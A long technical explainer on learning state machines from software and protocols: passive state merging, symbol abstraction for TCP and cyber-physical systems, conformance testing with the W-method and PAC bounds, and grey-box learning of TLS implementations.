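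This faster version solved 311 of the 1,000 problems. On a separate set of 100 problems, the median error rate was 0.4% when the algorithm turned unmergeable blue states red before merging anything, and 39% when it merged first. Merging first leaves fewer candidate merges to choose from, so a high-scoring one is less likely to be available. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) still describes EDSM as the state of the art in passive learning of finite automata.

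### Learning from logs without rejected strings

A log of a working system seldom includes examples of what the system would not do. Recorded outputs can make up for this, because two states that give different outputs for the same input can't be the same state of a deterministic machine. A plain list of events has no outputs to compare, so the learner needs another way to decide which states are different.

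The k-tails method, which Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman published in 1972, merges two states if the recordings show the same ways of finishing within k more symbols, where k is a fixed number. Suppose the log consists of b, ba and baa. With k = 1, the states after b and ba match, since from either one a recording can stop immediately or after one more a. Merging them creates the loop and gives the correct protocol. With k = 2, they no longer match, because only b has a recorded continuation of two a's. No states merge, so the model accepts only the three strings in the log.

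Gold's result means that the recordings can't determine how far to generalise, so the user of k-tails decides this by choosing k. Choosing a small k means assuming that a short stretch of future behaviour is enough to recognise a state, which would be wrong for a system in which two states behave differently only after a long delay.

Frequencies offer another way out. Carrasco and Oncina (1994), in *Learning Stochastic Regular Grammars by Means of a State Merging Method*, introduced ALERGIA, which counts how often the recordings take each transition in the prefix tree. Suppose the recordings reach one state n₁ times and continue with a certain symbol f₁ times, and that the counts for another state are n₂ and f₂. The two frequencies are compatible if

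|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(0.5 ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

The algorithm applies this test to every symbol and to how often recordings end, then repeats it for the states that follow. The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an observed frequency differs from the true one by more than a given amount. The user chooses α, and a smaller value widens the margin, so the algorithm merges more states.

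For example, if α is 0.05, the square root is about 1.358. "Push" follows one state in 30 of 100 cases and another in 180 of 400. The frequencies, 0.30 and 0.45, differ by 0.15. The margin is 1.358 × (0.1 + 0.05), or about 0.204, so this test allows the merge. If ten times as much data showed the same frequencies, the margin would shrink to about 0.064 and the states would stay separate. ALERGIA therefore tends to merge states that are different when it has few recordings.

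ALERGIA doesn't need rejected strings because it assumes that a machine with fixed probabilities produced the recordings. Gold's learner can't conclude anything from a string that hasn't appeared yet. Under ALERGIA's assumption, a continuation that never appears in thousands of visits to a state is probably impossible there, or at least very rare. *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) describes a class of algorithms that can identify the structure of the smallest such machine from its random output.

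### One framework for many algorithms

All these tree-based methods follow a similar procedure and differ mainly in how they judge a merge. Von Berg and Aichernig used this similarity to add a general state-merging framework to AALpy, which had until then focused on active learning. The framework stores every model as a machine with a count on each transition. The user chooses Mealy or Moore outputs and deterministic, non-deterministic or probabilistic transitions, and can supply a compatibility test and a scoring rule. RPNI needs neither, since it accepts any merge that keeps the machine deterministic. EDSM needs a scoring function of a few lines. The framework has learned automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes on a laptop. But LearnLib's version of RPNI was about seven times as fast on the Abbadingo data.

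Von Berg and Aichernig compared several merging rules on a simulated car alarm with a fault. When the car is locked but open, the alarm fails to register a closing door 10% of the time. They used 200 traces, each with 10 to 20 random inputs. IOAlergia, a version of ALERGIA for systems with inputs and outputs, merged too much and returned a model with the wrong number of states. Adding EDSM's scoring and a compatibility check on the merged machine left one important mistake. The model combined the faulty armed state with the working one, so it contained less information about how to reproduce the fault.

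A rule based on knowledge of cars gave the same result. Whether the car is locked depends on whether the number of lock actions so far is odd or even, and whether it is open depends on the number of door actions in the same way. The rule forbade merging states that differed in whether the car was locked or open. Another variant assumed that the system was deterministic and that about 1% of the outputs were recording errors. It learned a perfect model of an alarm without the fault. This would be correct if the unusual outputs were recording errors, but here they were the behaviour an investigator would most want to find.

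### What the recordings leave out

Passive learning doesn't interfere with the system, so it can't crash a controller or use up a limited number of attempts. It also works on events that nobody could repeat. The recordings show how people use the system, which matters when learning a Markov chain. An active learner chooses its own inputs, so their frequencies don't reflect ordinary use.

But recordings of ordinary use may not show everything a system can do. On the turnstile that stores up to two credits, even a passenger who pays twice doesn't reveal the third state if everyone who follows also pays. A passive learner will therefore merge the states for one and two credits, however many recordings of paying passengers it gets. An active learner with a sufficiently thorough set of tests would deliberately try the sequence that separates them, which is two payments followed by two pushes.

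A gap in a passively learned model is also hard to interpret. If a state has no transition for "push", the system may refuse a push there, or nobody may have tried one. RPNI treats the gap as a rejection. The tree is the same in both cases, so a reader has to check how the recordings were made.

Random inputs reduce the problem but require more data. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* (2022) refers to earlier experiments in which passive learning from random input sequences needed a much larger data set than active learning to cover the same behaviour. Much of a random sequence repeats behaviour that the data already cover, whereas an active learner chooses queries to settle the distinctions that remain open.

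Passive learning can use traces from a stateful fuzzer, a program that sends a system unusual or malformed messages while tracking the system's state. *Uses of Active and Passive Learning in Stateful Fuzzing* (2024) argues that passive learning from such traces can approximate a system's state machine much faster than active learning can. The result may also be more detailed, because active learners usually rearrange well-formed messages from a fixed alphabet, whereas a fuzzer also corrupts the messages themselves. The model's quality still depends heavily on how much of the system the fuzzer reaches.

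## How are real signals and messages reduced to a few symbols?

The algorithms described so far need a finite alphabet, preferably a small one, but few real systems come with one. Every TCP packet carries two 32-bit numbers that keep the data in order, and these alone allow 2⁶⁴ combinations. An autopilot's inputs are continuous signals. *Combining Model Learning and Model Checking to Analyze TCP Implementations*, a study of the TCP software in Windows, Linux and FreeBSD, notes that learning algorithms are effective only with small sets of inputs, for example fewer than 100.

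An abstraction maps many raw values to each symbol. The learner can't distinguish values that share a symbol, so the abstraction limits what the model can show. According to the survey *Model Learning* (2019), researchers normally define the abstraction by hand.

### A translator between learner and system

In active learning, a program called a mapper sits between the learner and the system. It turns each symbol from the learner into a concrete message, sends the message to the system, and turns the reply back into a symbol.

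The opening of a TCP connection illustrates how the mapper works. The values 100 and 7,000 are made up, but the translation rules come from the TCP study.

| Stage | Flags | Sequence number | Acknowledgement number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol from the learner | SYN | valid | valid |
| Packet to the server | SYN | 100 | 0 |
| Packet from the server | SYN+ACK | 7,000 | 101 |
| Symbol returned to the learner | SYN+ACK | fresh | next |

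SYN is the flag used to request a new connection. Since no connection exists yet, any sequence number is valid, and the only valid acknowledgement number is zero. The mapper picks 100 as the sequence number, and a second program builds the packet and sends it. The server replies with sequence number 7,000, which matches nothing the mapper has stored, so the mapper labels it "fresh". The acknowledgement number in the reply is 101, one more than the sequence number the mapper sent, so the mapper labels it "next". If no packet arrives within a set time, the learner receives the symbol "timeout" instead.

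To complete the connection, the learner sends "ACK, valid, valid", which the mapper must translate using the numbers it remembers from earlier packets. *TCP case study with ns-2*, which documents a similar mapper for a simulated server, states that a valid sequence number repeats the last acknowledgement number received, and a valid acknowledgement number is one more than the last sequence number received. The mapper therefore fills in 101 and 7,001. In another session the numbers would be completely different, but the learner would see the same symbols, and a small state machine can capture this regularity.

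Formally, the mapper is a deterministic Mealy machine too. It reads concrete messages, outputs symbols and updates its stored values. It runs forwards to translate the system's replies, but it has to run backwards for the learner's inputs, searching for a concrete message that would translate to the requested symbol. Sometimes no such message exists. The TCP study gives the example of a login mapper that treats the first password entered as the correct one. No message can translate to "wrong password" on the first attempt, so the mapper returns a special symbol without contacting the system.

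The TCP researchers had to leave a good deal out. Their alphabet contains only packets with valid numbers, because a server might accept an invalid number, ignore it or start a recovery procedure, and sorting all invalid numbers by their effects was not feasible by hand. They also limited each packet to one byte of data, allowed one connection at a time and ignored retransmissions. On Linux they dropped the command for sending data, because the system occasionally merged new packets with earlier ones. They found these restrictions limiting, since known TCP bugs often involve invalid numbers.

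If an abstract machine is correct, translating it back into concrete messages gives a model that allows everything the real software does with the messages its alphabet covers, and possibly more. Researchers can then use model checking, which automatically tests whether a state machine satisfies a formally stated property. If the property holds for every run of the translated model, it also holds for the software within that alphabet. A violation needs to be checked against the software, because it may occur in a run that only the abstraction allows.

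Fortz and colleagues call hand-crafted mappers tedious to build and count them among the limits on active learning. *Learning-Based Testing the Sliding Window Behavior* (2017) finds the same difficulty in earlier studies of TLS, TCP and SSH, and attributes it largely to the need to hide behaviour that the learner's type of model can't express. But the work can be reused across many systems. *An Automated Blackbox Noncompliance Checker for QUIC Server Implementations* (2025) uses one test harness for 19 implementations of QUIC, a newer transport protocol.

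### Symbols that are too coarse or too fine

Suppose the three-state turnstile accepts one-euro and two-euro coins, and a two-euro coin adds two credits. If the alphabet has a single symbol "coin" for both, the deterministic turnstile looks random, because the sequence coin, push, push has two possible results. The second push is blocked if the coin was one euro and turns the arm if it was two.

Contradictory answers are the better outcome, because they at least warn the experimenter. If the mapper always inserted one-euro coins, the answers would be consistent, but the learned model would leave out what a two-euro coin does. The TCP researchers had a similar problem when they first used a constraint solver to choose the concrete numbers. It picked zero whenever it could, which hardly tested whether all the values a symbol represented behaved alike. They switched to random values, favouring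 numbers that had already appeared in the same run and the numbers that follow them.

Fortz and colleagues describe Tomte, a tool that derives its mapper by counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It starts with a coarse abstraction and splits it where a counterexample shows that values grouped together have different effects.

An alphabet can also be too fine. Separate symbols for coins minted in different years would add transitions, and queries to learn them, without adding any information. Finer outputs can be worse, because they add states. If the turnstile displayed a running count of passengers from 0 to 999 and the alphabet included the display, each of the three credit states would split into a thousand, for a total of 3,000. All of them would be real, but they would make it hard to see the three credit states that explain when the arm turns.

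### Letting the data choose the ranges

Choosing symbols is harder for physical systems, since a temperature or a flow rate has no natural dividing lines. In *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems* (2019), a mapper translates between symbols and ranges of concrete values, but somebody still has to set the ranges. Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues automate this step with a passive method called MELA in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (2026).

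MELA was tried on two systems. The first is a commercial intrusion detector that runs on a router and checks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It reports one of five states: Safe, Warning, Tending Warning, Tending Alert or Alert. The second is a simulated autopilot for a small aircraft, the De Havilland Beaver, which should reach a given altitude within 500 seconds. The output shows whether the aircraft failed to meet this requirement, met it with small oscillations around the given altitude, or met it robustly.

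MELA first runs the system on varied inputs and samples the signals at regular intervals, every ten seconds for the detector and every second for the autopilot. It then decides which inputs to keep. The user names those that the requirements mention, such as whether the traffic comes from an attacker. MELA ranks the rest by information gain, which measures how much knowing an input u reduces the uncertainty about the system's state o:

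gain(u) = H(o) − H(o | u).

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. If half the samples are Safe and half are Alert, H(o) is one bit. An input that always reveals the state has a gain of one bit, and an input unrelated to the state has a gain of zero. For the detector, MELA kept the number of flows (separate streams of traffic through the router) and the number of flows with no reply. It discarded the port, the protocol and the packet size.

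Next, a decision tree divides each numeric input into ranges. It splits the samples at a series of thresholds, chosen so that the samples in each final group mostly share one system state. MELA uses a threshold only if it leads to a group that contains at least 20% of the samples, with at least 70% of that group in the same state. In one example, the thresholds for the number of flows are 454 and 3,500, so samples with 82, 767 and 4,331 flows become "low", "medium" and "high".

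The ranges may still be too coarse. Ayoughi and colleagues illustrate this with two recordings of a single input x. In the first, x goes from 35 to 47 and the system enters state 1. In the second, x goes from 35 to 52 and the system enters state 3. If "medium" runs from 40 to 60, both recordings become "low, medium" but end in different states, which no deterministic machine can reproduce. MELA then grows a deeper tree, which might split "medium" at 48. If contradictions remain at the maximum depth, it deletes the recordings that conflict with the most others. In the two case studies, it deleted only 0.1% of the recordings. Deletion is riskier than splitting because it could discard a rare but real behaviour like the car alarm's fault.

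Finally, RPNI merges the symbolic traces into a Moore machine, with the recorded outputs taking the place of rejected traces.

### How much the ranges matter

For comparison, Ayoughi and colleagues built a second set of machines from the same recordings. They took the inputs from a domain expert or from documentation, and divided each numeric range into as many intervals as MELA had, all of equal width. The experts' inputs were the same as MELA's, so the comparison mainly tests where the cuts should go and provides little evidence about information gain.

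Across 15 pairs of machines, MELA's averaged 49.20% fewer states and transitions and 41.71% higher accuracy, measured as the share of unseen traces that a machine reproduces from beginning to end. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant in six of the nine comparisons for the detector, all three for the climbing aircraft and none of the three for the descending aircraft.

The sizes varied enormously. Each cell below gives the number of states in MELA's machine, followed by the number in the equal-width machine.

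| Recordings | Flows, or pitch | Unreplied flows, or throttle | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, attack from one source, three states seen | 3 / 290 | 19 / 29 | 3 / 23 |
| Detector, attack from one source, five states seen | 47 / 410 | 121 / 178 | 46 / 167 |
| Detector, attack from many sources | 3 / 284 | 17 / 24 | 3 / 20 |
| Autopilot, climbing | 53 / 76 | 133 / 180 | 53 / 76 |
| Autopilot, descending | 40 / 59 | 126 / 178 | 40 / 59 |

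The reduction in states is about 70% for the detector but only 30% for the autopilot. Faghihi (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Automata-Based Modelling of Simulink Autopilot System*, applied MELA to an autopilot alone and found smaller gains over a manual baseline, with 11.6% fewer states and transitions and 18.5% higher accuracy. The gain evidently depends on the system and on how bad the manual ranges are.

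Badly placed cuts produce more states, even though both methods used the same number of intervals. The likely reason is that a deterministic machine can produce different outputs only from different inputs or different histories. When the cuts hide a difference in the inputs, the learner has to attribute the difference in outputs to history, so it adds states. The throttle machines are the extreme case. With equal widths, they ended up with a single input symbol, and a deterministic machine with one symbol can only count steps. The 180 states of the climbing model are in effect a step counter. MELA's version, with two symbols, 133 states and 163 transitions, is close to one too, since most of its states have only one recorded way to continue.

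Seven of MELA's nine detector machines reached 100% accuracy on 500 test traces. The autopilot's three climbing models also scored 100%, and its three descending models scored 86.96%, but its test sets contained only six traces each. Six correct predictions are weak evidence for a machine with 133 states. No fraction of six traces equals 86.96%, so the descent figure must come from counting something smaller than whole traces.

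### What the requirements left open

Under its written requirements, the detector should move in stages from Safe to Warning to Alert when an attack happens, and back in stages when it stops. The requirements don't specify how much traffic counts as an attack worth reacting to, and they omit the two "tending" states. Ayoughi and colleagues used model checking on the learned machines to fill in these gaps. To guard against errors from merging, they reported a violation only if it also occurred in the original prefix tree.

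The detector does not react to attacks with a low number of flows. Medium-flow attacks move it from Safe to Warning or Tending Warning, and only high-flow attacks take it to the alert levels. The detector returns from Warning to Safe when normal traffic is low, but medium-flow normal traffic keeps it in Warning. The tending states appear only in attacks from a single source. From these states, medium flows never lead to Alert, while high flows lead to Tending Alert or Alert.

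Read literally, the requirements fail for low-flow attacks. The domain expert didn't consider this a fault, because such attacks don't degrade the service and the detector isn't supposed to escalate. The expert also confirmed that attacks from many sources involve more flows and so bypass the tending states. The findings on these states didn't contradict the expert's intuition, but the expert found them useful as systematic evidence of behaviour that occasional observation might miss. The findings also led Ayoughi and colleagues to propose a more precise requirement that accounts for traffic volume.

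Some of the results are less informative than they look because many of the detector's properties held only vacuously. A property of the form "if A happens, B follows" holds vacuously when A never happens. The machines contain no case of normal traffic arriving while the detector is in Alert, so the first stage of recovery, from Alert back to Warning, was not tested. They also contain no high-flow normal traffic, so they can't show how the detector would treat a sudden rush of legitimate visitors. The expert considered this absence realistic, since very high numbers of flows come from attackers, but the traffic came from a simulated network of three laptops. Ayoughi and colleagues acknowledge that a vacuous result can mean either that a situation is impossible or that the simulator never produced it.

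The autopilot models revealed missing preconditions. The aircraft reaches a higher altitude in time only if its nose points upward and it has enough throttle. Both conditions agree with the documentation.

### Machines that keep more of the data

Another option, besides improving the alphabet, is to use a symbolic automaton, a richer kind of machine whose transitions carry conditions such as "from 454 up to 3,500" instead of single symbols. The algorithm of Irie and colleagues learns both the states and the conditions. It tests a small set of concrete inputs, generalises each into a range, and adds inputs to the set when a counterexample shows that a range is wrong. This removes the need for a hand-made abstraction, but each boundary requires additional queries, and a misplaced boundary stays in the model if no counterexample exposes it.

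A register automaton can store values and compare later ones with them, so part of the mapper's memory becomes visible in the model. Fortz and colleagues report that current algorithms can compare values only for equality or order and run an excessive number of tests. Timed automata have clocks, which would let them represent the retransmissions that the TCP researchers had to ignore. An algorithm now exists for learning all deterministic timed automata, but Fortz and colleagues say its very fine distinctions limit its practical use.

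Hybrid automata preserve the most detail from the original signals. Each state is a mode, such as a tank filling or draining, in which quantities change continuously according to that mode's equations. *Data-Driven Identification of Models for Discrete and Hybrid Systems* (Plambeck, 2026) develops two algorithms that recover these equations from recordings by symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. The algorithms also use the dynamics to locate the points where the system switches modes. A hybrid automaton could keep an aircraft's rate of climb, whereas MELA's machines record only whether the requirement is met.

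Learning a model that combines these features takes a lot of computation. The condition of a system with clocks and registers depends on its current state and the value of every clock and register, so the number of possible conditions multiplies. Fortz and colleagues list learning such combined models as an open problem in the field.

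## How closely does the learned machine match the real system?

Active learning on a real system uses conformance testing to answer equivalence queries. The tester runs selected input sequences and compares the system's outputs with the hypothesis's. If they all match, the answer is "yes" and learning ends. How much that proves depends on how the tester chose the sequences and what the tester assumes about the system.

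### Why passing every test is not proof

In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) argue that no finite set of tests can prove that the learned machine matches the real system. If the longest test has N inputs, a system that behaves like the learned machine for the first N inputs and differently after that would pass every test. For example, a turnstile that matches the learned machine until it unlocks for good at the 10,000th input after a reset would pass any set of tests with at most 9,999 inputs each.

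Such a turnstile needs thousands of states to keep count. A tester who assumes that the system has at most m states can rule it out, and a finite set of tests is then enough to check whether the learned machine matches the system. If two machines with n and m states differ, some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs reveals the difference. For the two-state turnstile design and the three-state device, the limit is four inputs, which is the length of coin, coin, push, push.

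Trying every sequence up to this limit is infeasible for larger machines. With 8 possible inputs, a hypothesis of 10 states and a system of at most 11 states, the limit is 20 inputs long, and there are about 10¹⁸ sequences of that length.

### The W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a far smaller set of tests in the 1970s, which testers call the W-method. It uses the structure of the hypothesis to choose the sequences. If the hypothesis has n states and the system has at most n + k, each test joins three parts:

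1. An access sequence leads to one of the hypothesis's states. The set P contains one for each state, including the empty sequence for the initial state.
2. A middle part consists of any word of up to k + 1 inputs, including the empty word.
3. A distinguishing sequence comes from a set W, chosen so that any two states of the hypothesis give different outputs on at least one member.

The tester runs every combination. If the system passes them all and the assumption about its size is correct, it matches the hypothesis on every input sequence.

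*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) sets out the proof in two steps. First, the tests with an empty middle part show that the access sequences lead to n different states of the system, so at most k states remain. As long as some state remains unreached, at least one unreached state is a single input away from a reached one, so k more inputs are enough to reach them all. Second, the one remaining input is used to try every transition from every state, and the distinguishing sequences check where each transition leads.

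In the two-state turnstile design, the empty sequence and "coin" reach the two states, and the single input "push" is enough to distinguish them. This gives 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 tests for k = 0 and 2 × 7 × 1 = 14 for k = 1. The tester can skip several of these because they repeat other tests or are the beginnings of longer ones.

| Assumption | Sequences to run | Result on the real device |
|---|---|---|
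| k = 0, at most two states | push, push | passes |
| | coin, coin, push | passes |
| | coin, push, push | passes |
| k = 1, at most three states | push, coin, push | passes |
| | push, push, push | passes |
| | coin, coin, coin, push | passes |
| | coin, push, coin, push | passes |
| | coin, push, push, push | passes |
| | coin, coin, push, push | fails: the second push turns the arm |

With k = 0, the tester accepts the wrong machine because the device has one more state than the assumption allows. With k = 1, the tests find the stored credit. The learner then proposes the three-state machine, and testing starts again from this hypothesis. If the device could store a third credit, tests with k = 0 would again miss it and tests with k = 1 would find it. The final "yes" is therefore guaranteed to be correct only if the system has at most k more states than the last hypothesis.

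The number of tests rises quickly as k grows. The table below gives the counts for a hypothesis with 10 states, 8 inputs and 3 distinguishing sequences, before the tester removes duplicates.

| k | Middle parts | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 270 |
| 1 | 73 | 2,190 |
| 2 | 585 | 17,550 |
| 3 | 4,681 | 140,430 |

Each additional state multiplies the number of tests by about eight, because there are eight inputs. At one second per test, testing takes 37 minutes for k = 1 and 39 hours for k = 3.

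Vaandrager and Melse doubt that a small k is realistic, since every extra yes-or-no variable in a program could double its number of states. But a larger k takes more testing, so most researchers choose a small one. In *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (2022), McMahon Stone, Thomas and colleagues note that earlier studies of security protocols often searched to a depth of two. A search that shallow would have missed a flaw in a Wi-Fi router, which accepted weaker encryption after three failed attempts to connect.

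### Fewer tests or weaker assumptions

Leaving some inputs out of the middle part of each test can keep the number of tests manageable when k is larger. Kruger and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine that takes one-euro coins and has buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. The tea button never does anything. In the learner's current, incorrect hypothesis, the espresso button never changes the state either. With k = 2, the W-method generates 112 tests. If the middle part uses only the coin and the coffee button, 12 tests remain, which are enough to refute the hypothesis.

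Kruger and colleagues give three rules for choosing which inputs to keep. The simplest drops any input that, in every state of the hypothesis, has no effect or leads to a dead end. The second drops inputs that no longer matter from the current state onwards, such as messages that open a connection when the connection is already open. The third groups closely connected states into clusters and combines only inputs from the same cluster, because a system that accepts a username at some point probably accepts a password nearby.

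Each rule has its own completeness proof, which assumes that the remaining inputs are enough to reach the system's undiscovered states. Nobody can check this assumption on a black box. Kruger and colleagues therefore draw tests at random from all three reduced sets and the full W-method, favoring whichever set has produced counterexamples so far. A wrong assumption then slows learning but doesn't permanently hide a state.

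The mixture was tested on 23 models of components from ASML's chip-making machines, with 25 to 289 states and 10 to 177 inputs. Each learner was allowed 100 million input symbols and 50 attempts at each model. The mixture learned 12 of the models in at least 80% of its attempts, while a learner that used only the full alphabet learned 3 that reliably. The gain was slight on protocol models with at most 133 states, and there was almost none on randomly generated machines, probably because they have few useless inputs or clusters for the rules to use.

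Vaandrager and Melse examine what else the existing tests prove. Instead of limiting the number of states, they assume that every state of the system can be reached by an access sequence followed by at most k inputs, so there can be many undiscovered states as long as they are close to known ones. The model of the FreeBSD server from the TCP study has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the usual assumption covers systems with up to 57 states, whereas the new one includes systems with as many as 9,309.

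The W-method and several of its relatives are complete under this weaker assumption without any change, but three later methods that use fewer tests are not. For the two-state turnstile and systems of up to three states, one of these methods, SPYH, needs five sequences where the W-method needs six. Vaandrager and Melse constructed a faulty turnstile with five states that passes all five. It differs from the design on coin, push, coin, push, which is one of the W-method's six sequences.

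Researchers don't yet know how often real systems satisfy the new assumption. Vaandrager and Melse point to experiments by Felix Hübner and colleagues, who planted faults in the software of an airbag controller and a speed monitor. Tests from the W-method detected faults significantly better than conventional random tests did, even when the faults broke the assumption about size.

### What random tests can guarantee

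Angluin's 1987 paper also describes a guarantee that needs no assumption about the number of states. The tester draws input sequences at random from a fixed distribution and accepts the hypothesis if the system agrees on all of them. Two numbers define the guarantee. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable probability that a random sequence reveals a difference, and δ is the acceptable risk of approving a hypothesis that exceeds this tolerance. For hypothesis i, counted from 0, the required number of tests is

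(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + (i + 1) ln 2), rounded up.

To see why, suppose a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the sequences. The probability that r independent tests all miss the error is at most (1 − ε)^r, which is no more than e^(−εr). With r from the formula, this probability is at most δ/2 for the first hypothesis, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third, and so on. These probabilities add up to no more than δ, however many hypotheses the learner proposes.

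With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis needs 369 tests, the second 439 and the tenth 993. These numbers don't depend on the number of inputs or states, so the method remains practical for systems too large for the W-method. A hypothesis that meets this standard is usually called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. According to the comparison by Fortz and colleagues, AALpy has built-in PAC testing and LearnLib does not, though both offer the W-method.

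The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If every sequence of ten turnstile inputs is equally likely, the two-state machine is wrong about half the time and will almost certainly fail within a few tests. If the tests instead imitate passengers, and only one sequence in 1,000 reveals the second credit, the machine has about a 69% chance of passing all 369 tests. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the machine is wrong on only 0.1% of those sequences, which is within the 1% tolerance.

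Systems that interact with the outside world seldom have a fixed distribution of inputs. Logs can show roughly how a system is ordinarily used, but an attacker has no reason to behave like an ordinary user. McMahon Stone and colleagues use a toy protocol with four messages and a backdoor that bypasses authentication after twelve identical messages in a row. An attacker who knew about the backdoor would need one attempt, but if all four messages are equally likely at each step, a random sequence has only about a 1 in 17 million chance of starting with those twelve. Setting ε to that probability, with δ still at 0.05, would require about 62 million tests for the first hypothesis.

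The guarantee also weights differences only by how often they occur, so a skipped password check counts no more than an equally frequent wrong error code. A search that uses the structure of the hypothesis reveals more about rare but serious behaviour than a random sample does. Such searches have also found errors in models of neural networks where random tests had found none.

### Scoring a model learned from recordings

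A passive learner cannot test the system, and Fortz and colleagues note that passive algorithms typically give fewer guarantees about a model's quality. The usual substitute is to set aside some recordings during learning and then check how well the model handles them.

Three measures are common. Accuracy on unseen traces, as in the MELA study, is the share of traces that the model classifies correctly or reproduces in full. Replay fitness is more lenient and measures how much of a trace the model can follow before it gets stuck. Precision measures how much impossible behaviour the model rejects.

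These measures can rank the same models very differently. For example, in the small communication protocol, a legal sequence is one b followed by any number of a's, so only baaa is legal among the 16 sequences of four symbols. The prefix tree below contains the recordings b, ba and baa, and merging all its states gives the one-state machine.

| Model | Fitness on baaa | Illegal sequences rejected | Accuracy on all 16 sequences |
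|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | 75% | 15 of 15 | 94% |
| One-state machine | 100% | 0 of 15 | 6% |
| Correct machine | 100% | 15 of 15 | 100% |

The one-state machine accepts everything, so it has perfect fitness on these recordings and would have perfect fitness on any others with the same alphabet, but it doesn't show which sequences the protocol allows. If the test set contained only legal recordings, as most logs do, its accuracy would be 100% too.

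The prefix tree has the opposite problem. It follows the first three symbols of baaa and then gets stuck, so it wrongly rejects the only legal sequence in the test set. Its accuracy is still 94%, the same as a machine that rejected everything, because nearly all the test sequences are illegal.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard et al., 2021) measures a surrogate's fidelity to a classifier as the share of matching predictions, both overall and separately for positive and negative cases. It is harder for a trivial model to score well on both separate rates. The one-state machine would score 100% on legal sequences and 0% on illegal ones, and the prefix tree would score 0% and 100%.

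Poyiadzi and colleagues also consider coverage, the range of inputs for which a surrogate is supposed to hold. In their experiments, surrogates that had to imitate a neural network only near one chosen point generally achieved higher fidelity, or needed less complexity for the same fidelity. But a surrogate for a very small region may be of little use. For a learned state machine, the choice of alphabet determines the coverage.

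Precision is the hardest of the three to measure, because the recordings don't show which behaviour is impossible. Analysts often estimate it from how much of the behaviour a model allows appears in the recordings. By this standard, the correct machine scores lower for allowing baaa, which is legal but missing from the recordings, while the prefix tree gets a perfect score because it allows only the recorded traces. Gold's result implies that an analyst can't tell which model is right from recordings of legal behaviour alone, and also needs rejected traces, an expert or access to the system.

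### A printer controller checked against its code

The best way to check these methods is to try them on a system whose true state machine researchers can obtain in another way. *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software* (Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues, 2015) describes such a system, the Engine Status Manager, which is a software component in Océ printers and copiers. The researchers learned a model of it as a black box and built another directly from its code.

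LearnLib proposed hypotheses very effectively, but it could not find counterexamples to some that were still wrong. None of the existing conformance-testing methods that the researchers tried worked on this controller either. If learning had stopped when those tests found no counterexample, the resulting machine would have been missing states.

Identifying states takes much of the testing effort in a machine of this size. In the worst case, the W-method needs almost as many distinguishing sequences as there are states. Smeenk and colleagues instead used an algorithm by David Lee and Mihalis Yannakakis to build a procedure that chooses each input based on the outputs so far, as the second version of L# does. When no such procedure can identify every state, the algorithm builds one that narrows the possibilities to a few, and ordinary distinguishing sequences can separate those. On average,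 Smeenk and colleagues needed only three tests to verify a state.

The final machine has 3,410 states and 77 inputs, and learning it took around 60 million queries. According to Kruger and colleagues, the testing method first tries every pair of inputs from every state, then tries longer random sequences in place of the pairs. At three tests each, the pairs alone would take about 61 million tests for a machine of this size, so they probably account for most of the total. Trying every sequence of three inputs would take 77 times as many tests, or about 4.7 billion.

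The learned machine proved equivalent to the one built from the code. This is much stronger evidence than another round of tests, because a program can compare two known machines completely. It starts from both initial states, follows every input, and checks that the outputs agree for every pair of states it reaches. Black-box learning can therefore recover a large industrial controller exactly, at least for the chosen inputs and outputs. A weaker set of tests would have been misleading during learning, because an incorrect machine could have passed it.

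### Reading the program's memory

A black-box learner can't tell two states apart until their outputs differ, which may take many inputs. McMahon Stone and colleagues built StateInspector, a tool that also reads the running program's memory. It is a grey-box method because it needs a copy of the program that it can run and monitor, but not the source code.

StateInspector first runs the protocol several times, including runs with errors and timeouts, and takes snapshots of the program's memory. It looks for locations that always hold the same value after the same inputs but different values in different states. The tool can often use the values in these locations to recognise a state as soon as the program reaches it.

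Some of these locations are irrelevant. A program might count the messages it has received without ever using the count, and the changing number would make every message appear to lead to a new state. So when two states have produced the same outputs up to a set depth but differ in memory, StateInspector analyses the program's instructions to check whether the difference can affect later behaviour. If it can't, the tool merges the states. When the researchers switched this analysis off, learning didn't finish in nine of their case studies.

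For comparison, they ran TTT with a version of the W-method that searched to a depth of three. They used programs that implement TLS, first with a core set of messages and then with an extended set that included client certificates and other ways of exchanging keys. They stopped the black-box learner after three days if it showed no sign of finishing. A selection of the results:

| TLS server | Messages | StateInspector | Black-box learner |
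|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1g | core | 88 queries, 2 minutes | 175 queries, 2 minutes |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1g | core | 488 queries, 18 minutes | 5,819 queries, 42 minutes |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1g | extended | 2,454 queries, 4.4 hours | 20,898 queries, 21 hours |
| GnuTLS 3.6.14 | core | 973 queries, 36 minutes | 3,221 queries, 52 minutes |
| GnuTLS 3.6.14 | extended | 730 queries, 1.5 hours | unfinished after 66,000 queries |
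| RSA BSAFE 4.0.4 | core | 128 queries, 6 minutes | unfinished after 204,000 queries |

The black-box learner did not finish on one of the eight TLS programs with core messages and on four of six with extended messages. It also did not finish on IWD, a Wi-Fi program for Linux, where it produced a hypothesis after three hours but could not confirm it within eight. The unfinished cases included both programs in which StateInspector led to the discovery of officially registered vulnerabilities, so a small alphabet or an early stop can hide behaviour that matters for security.

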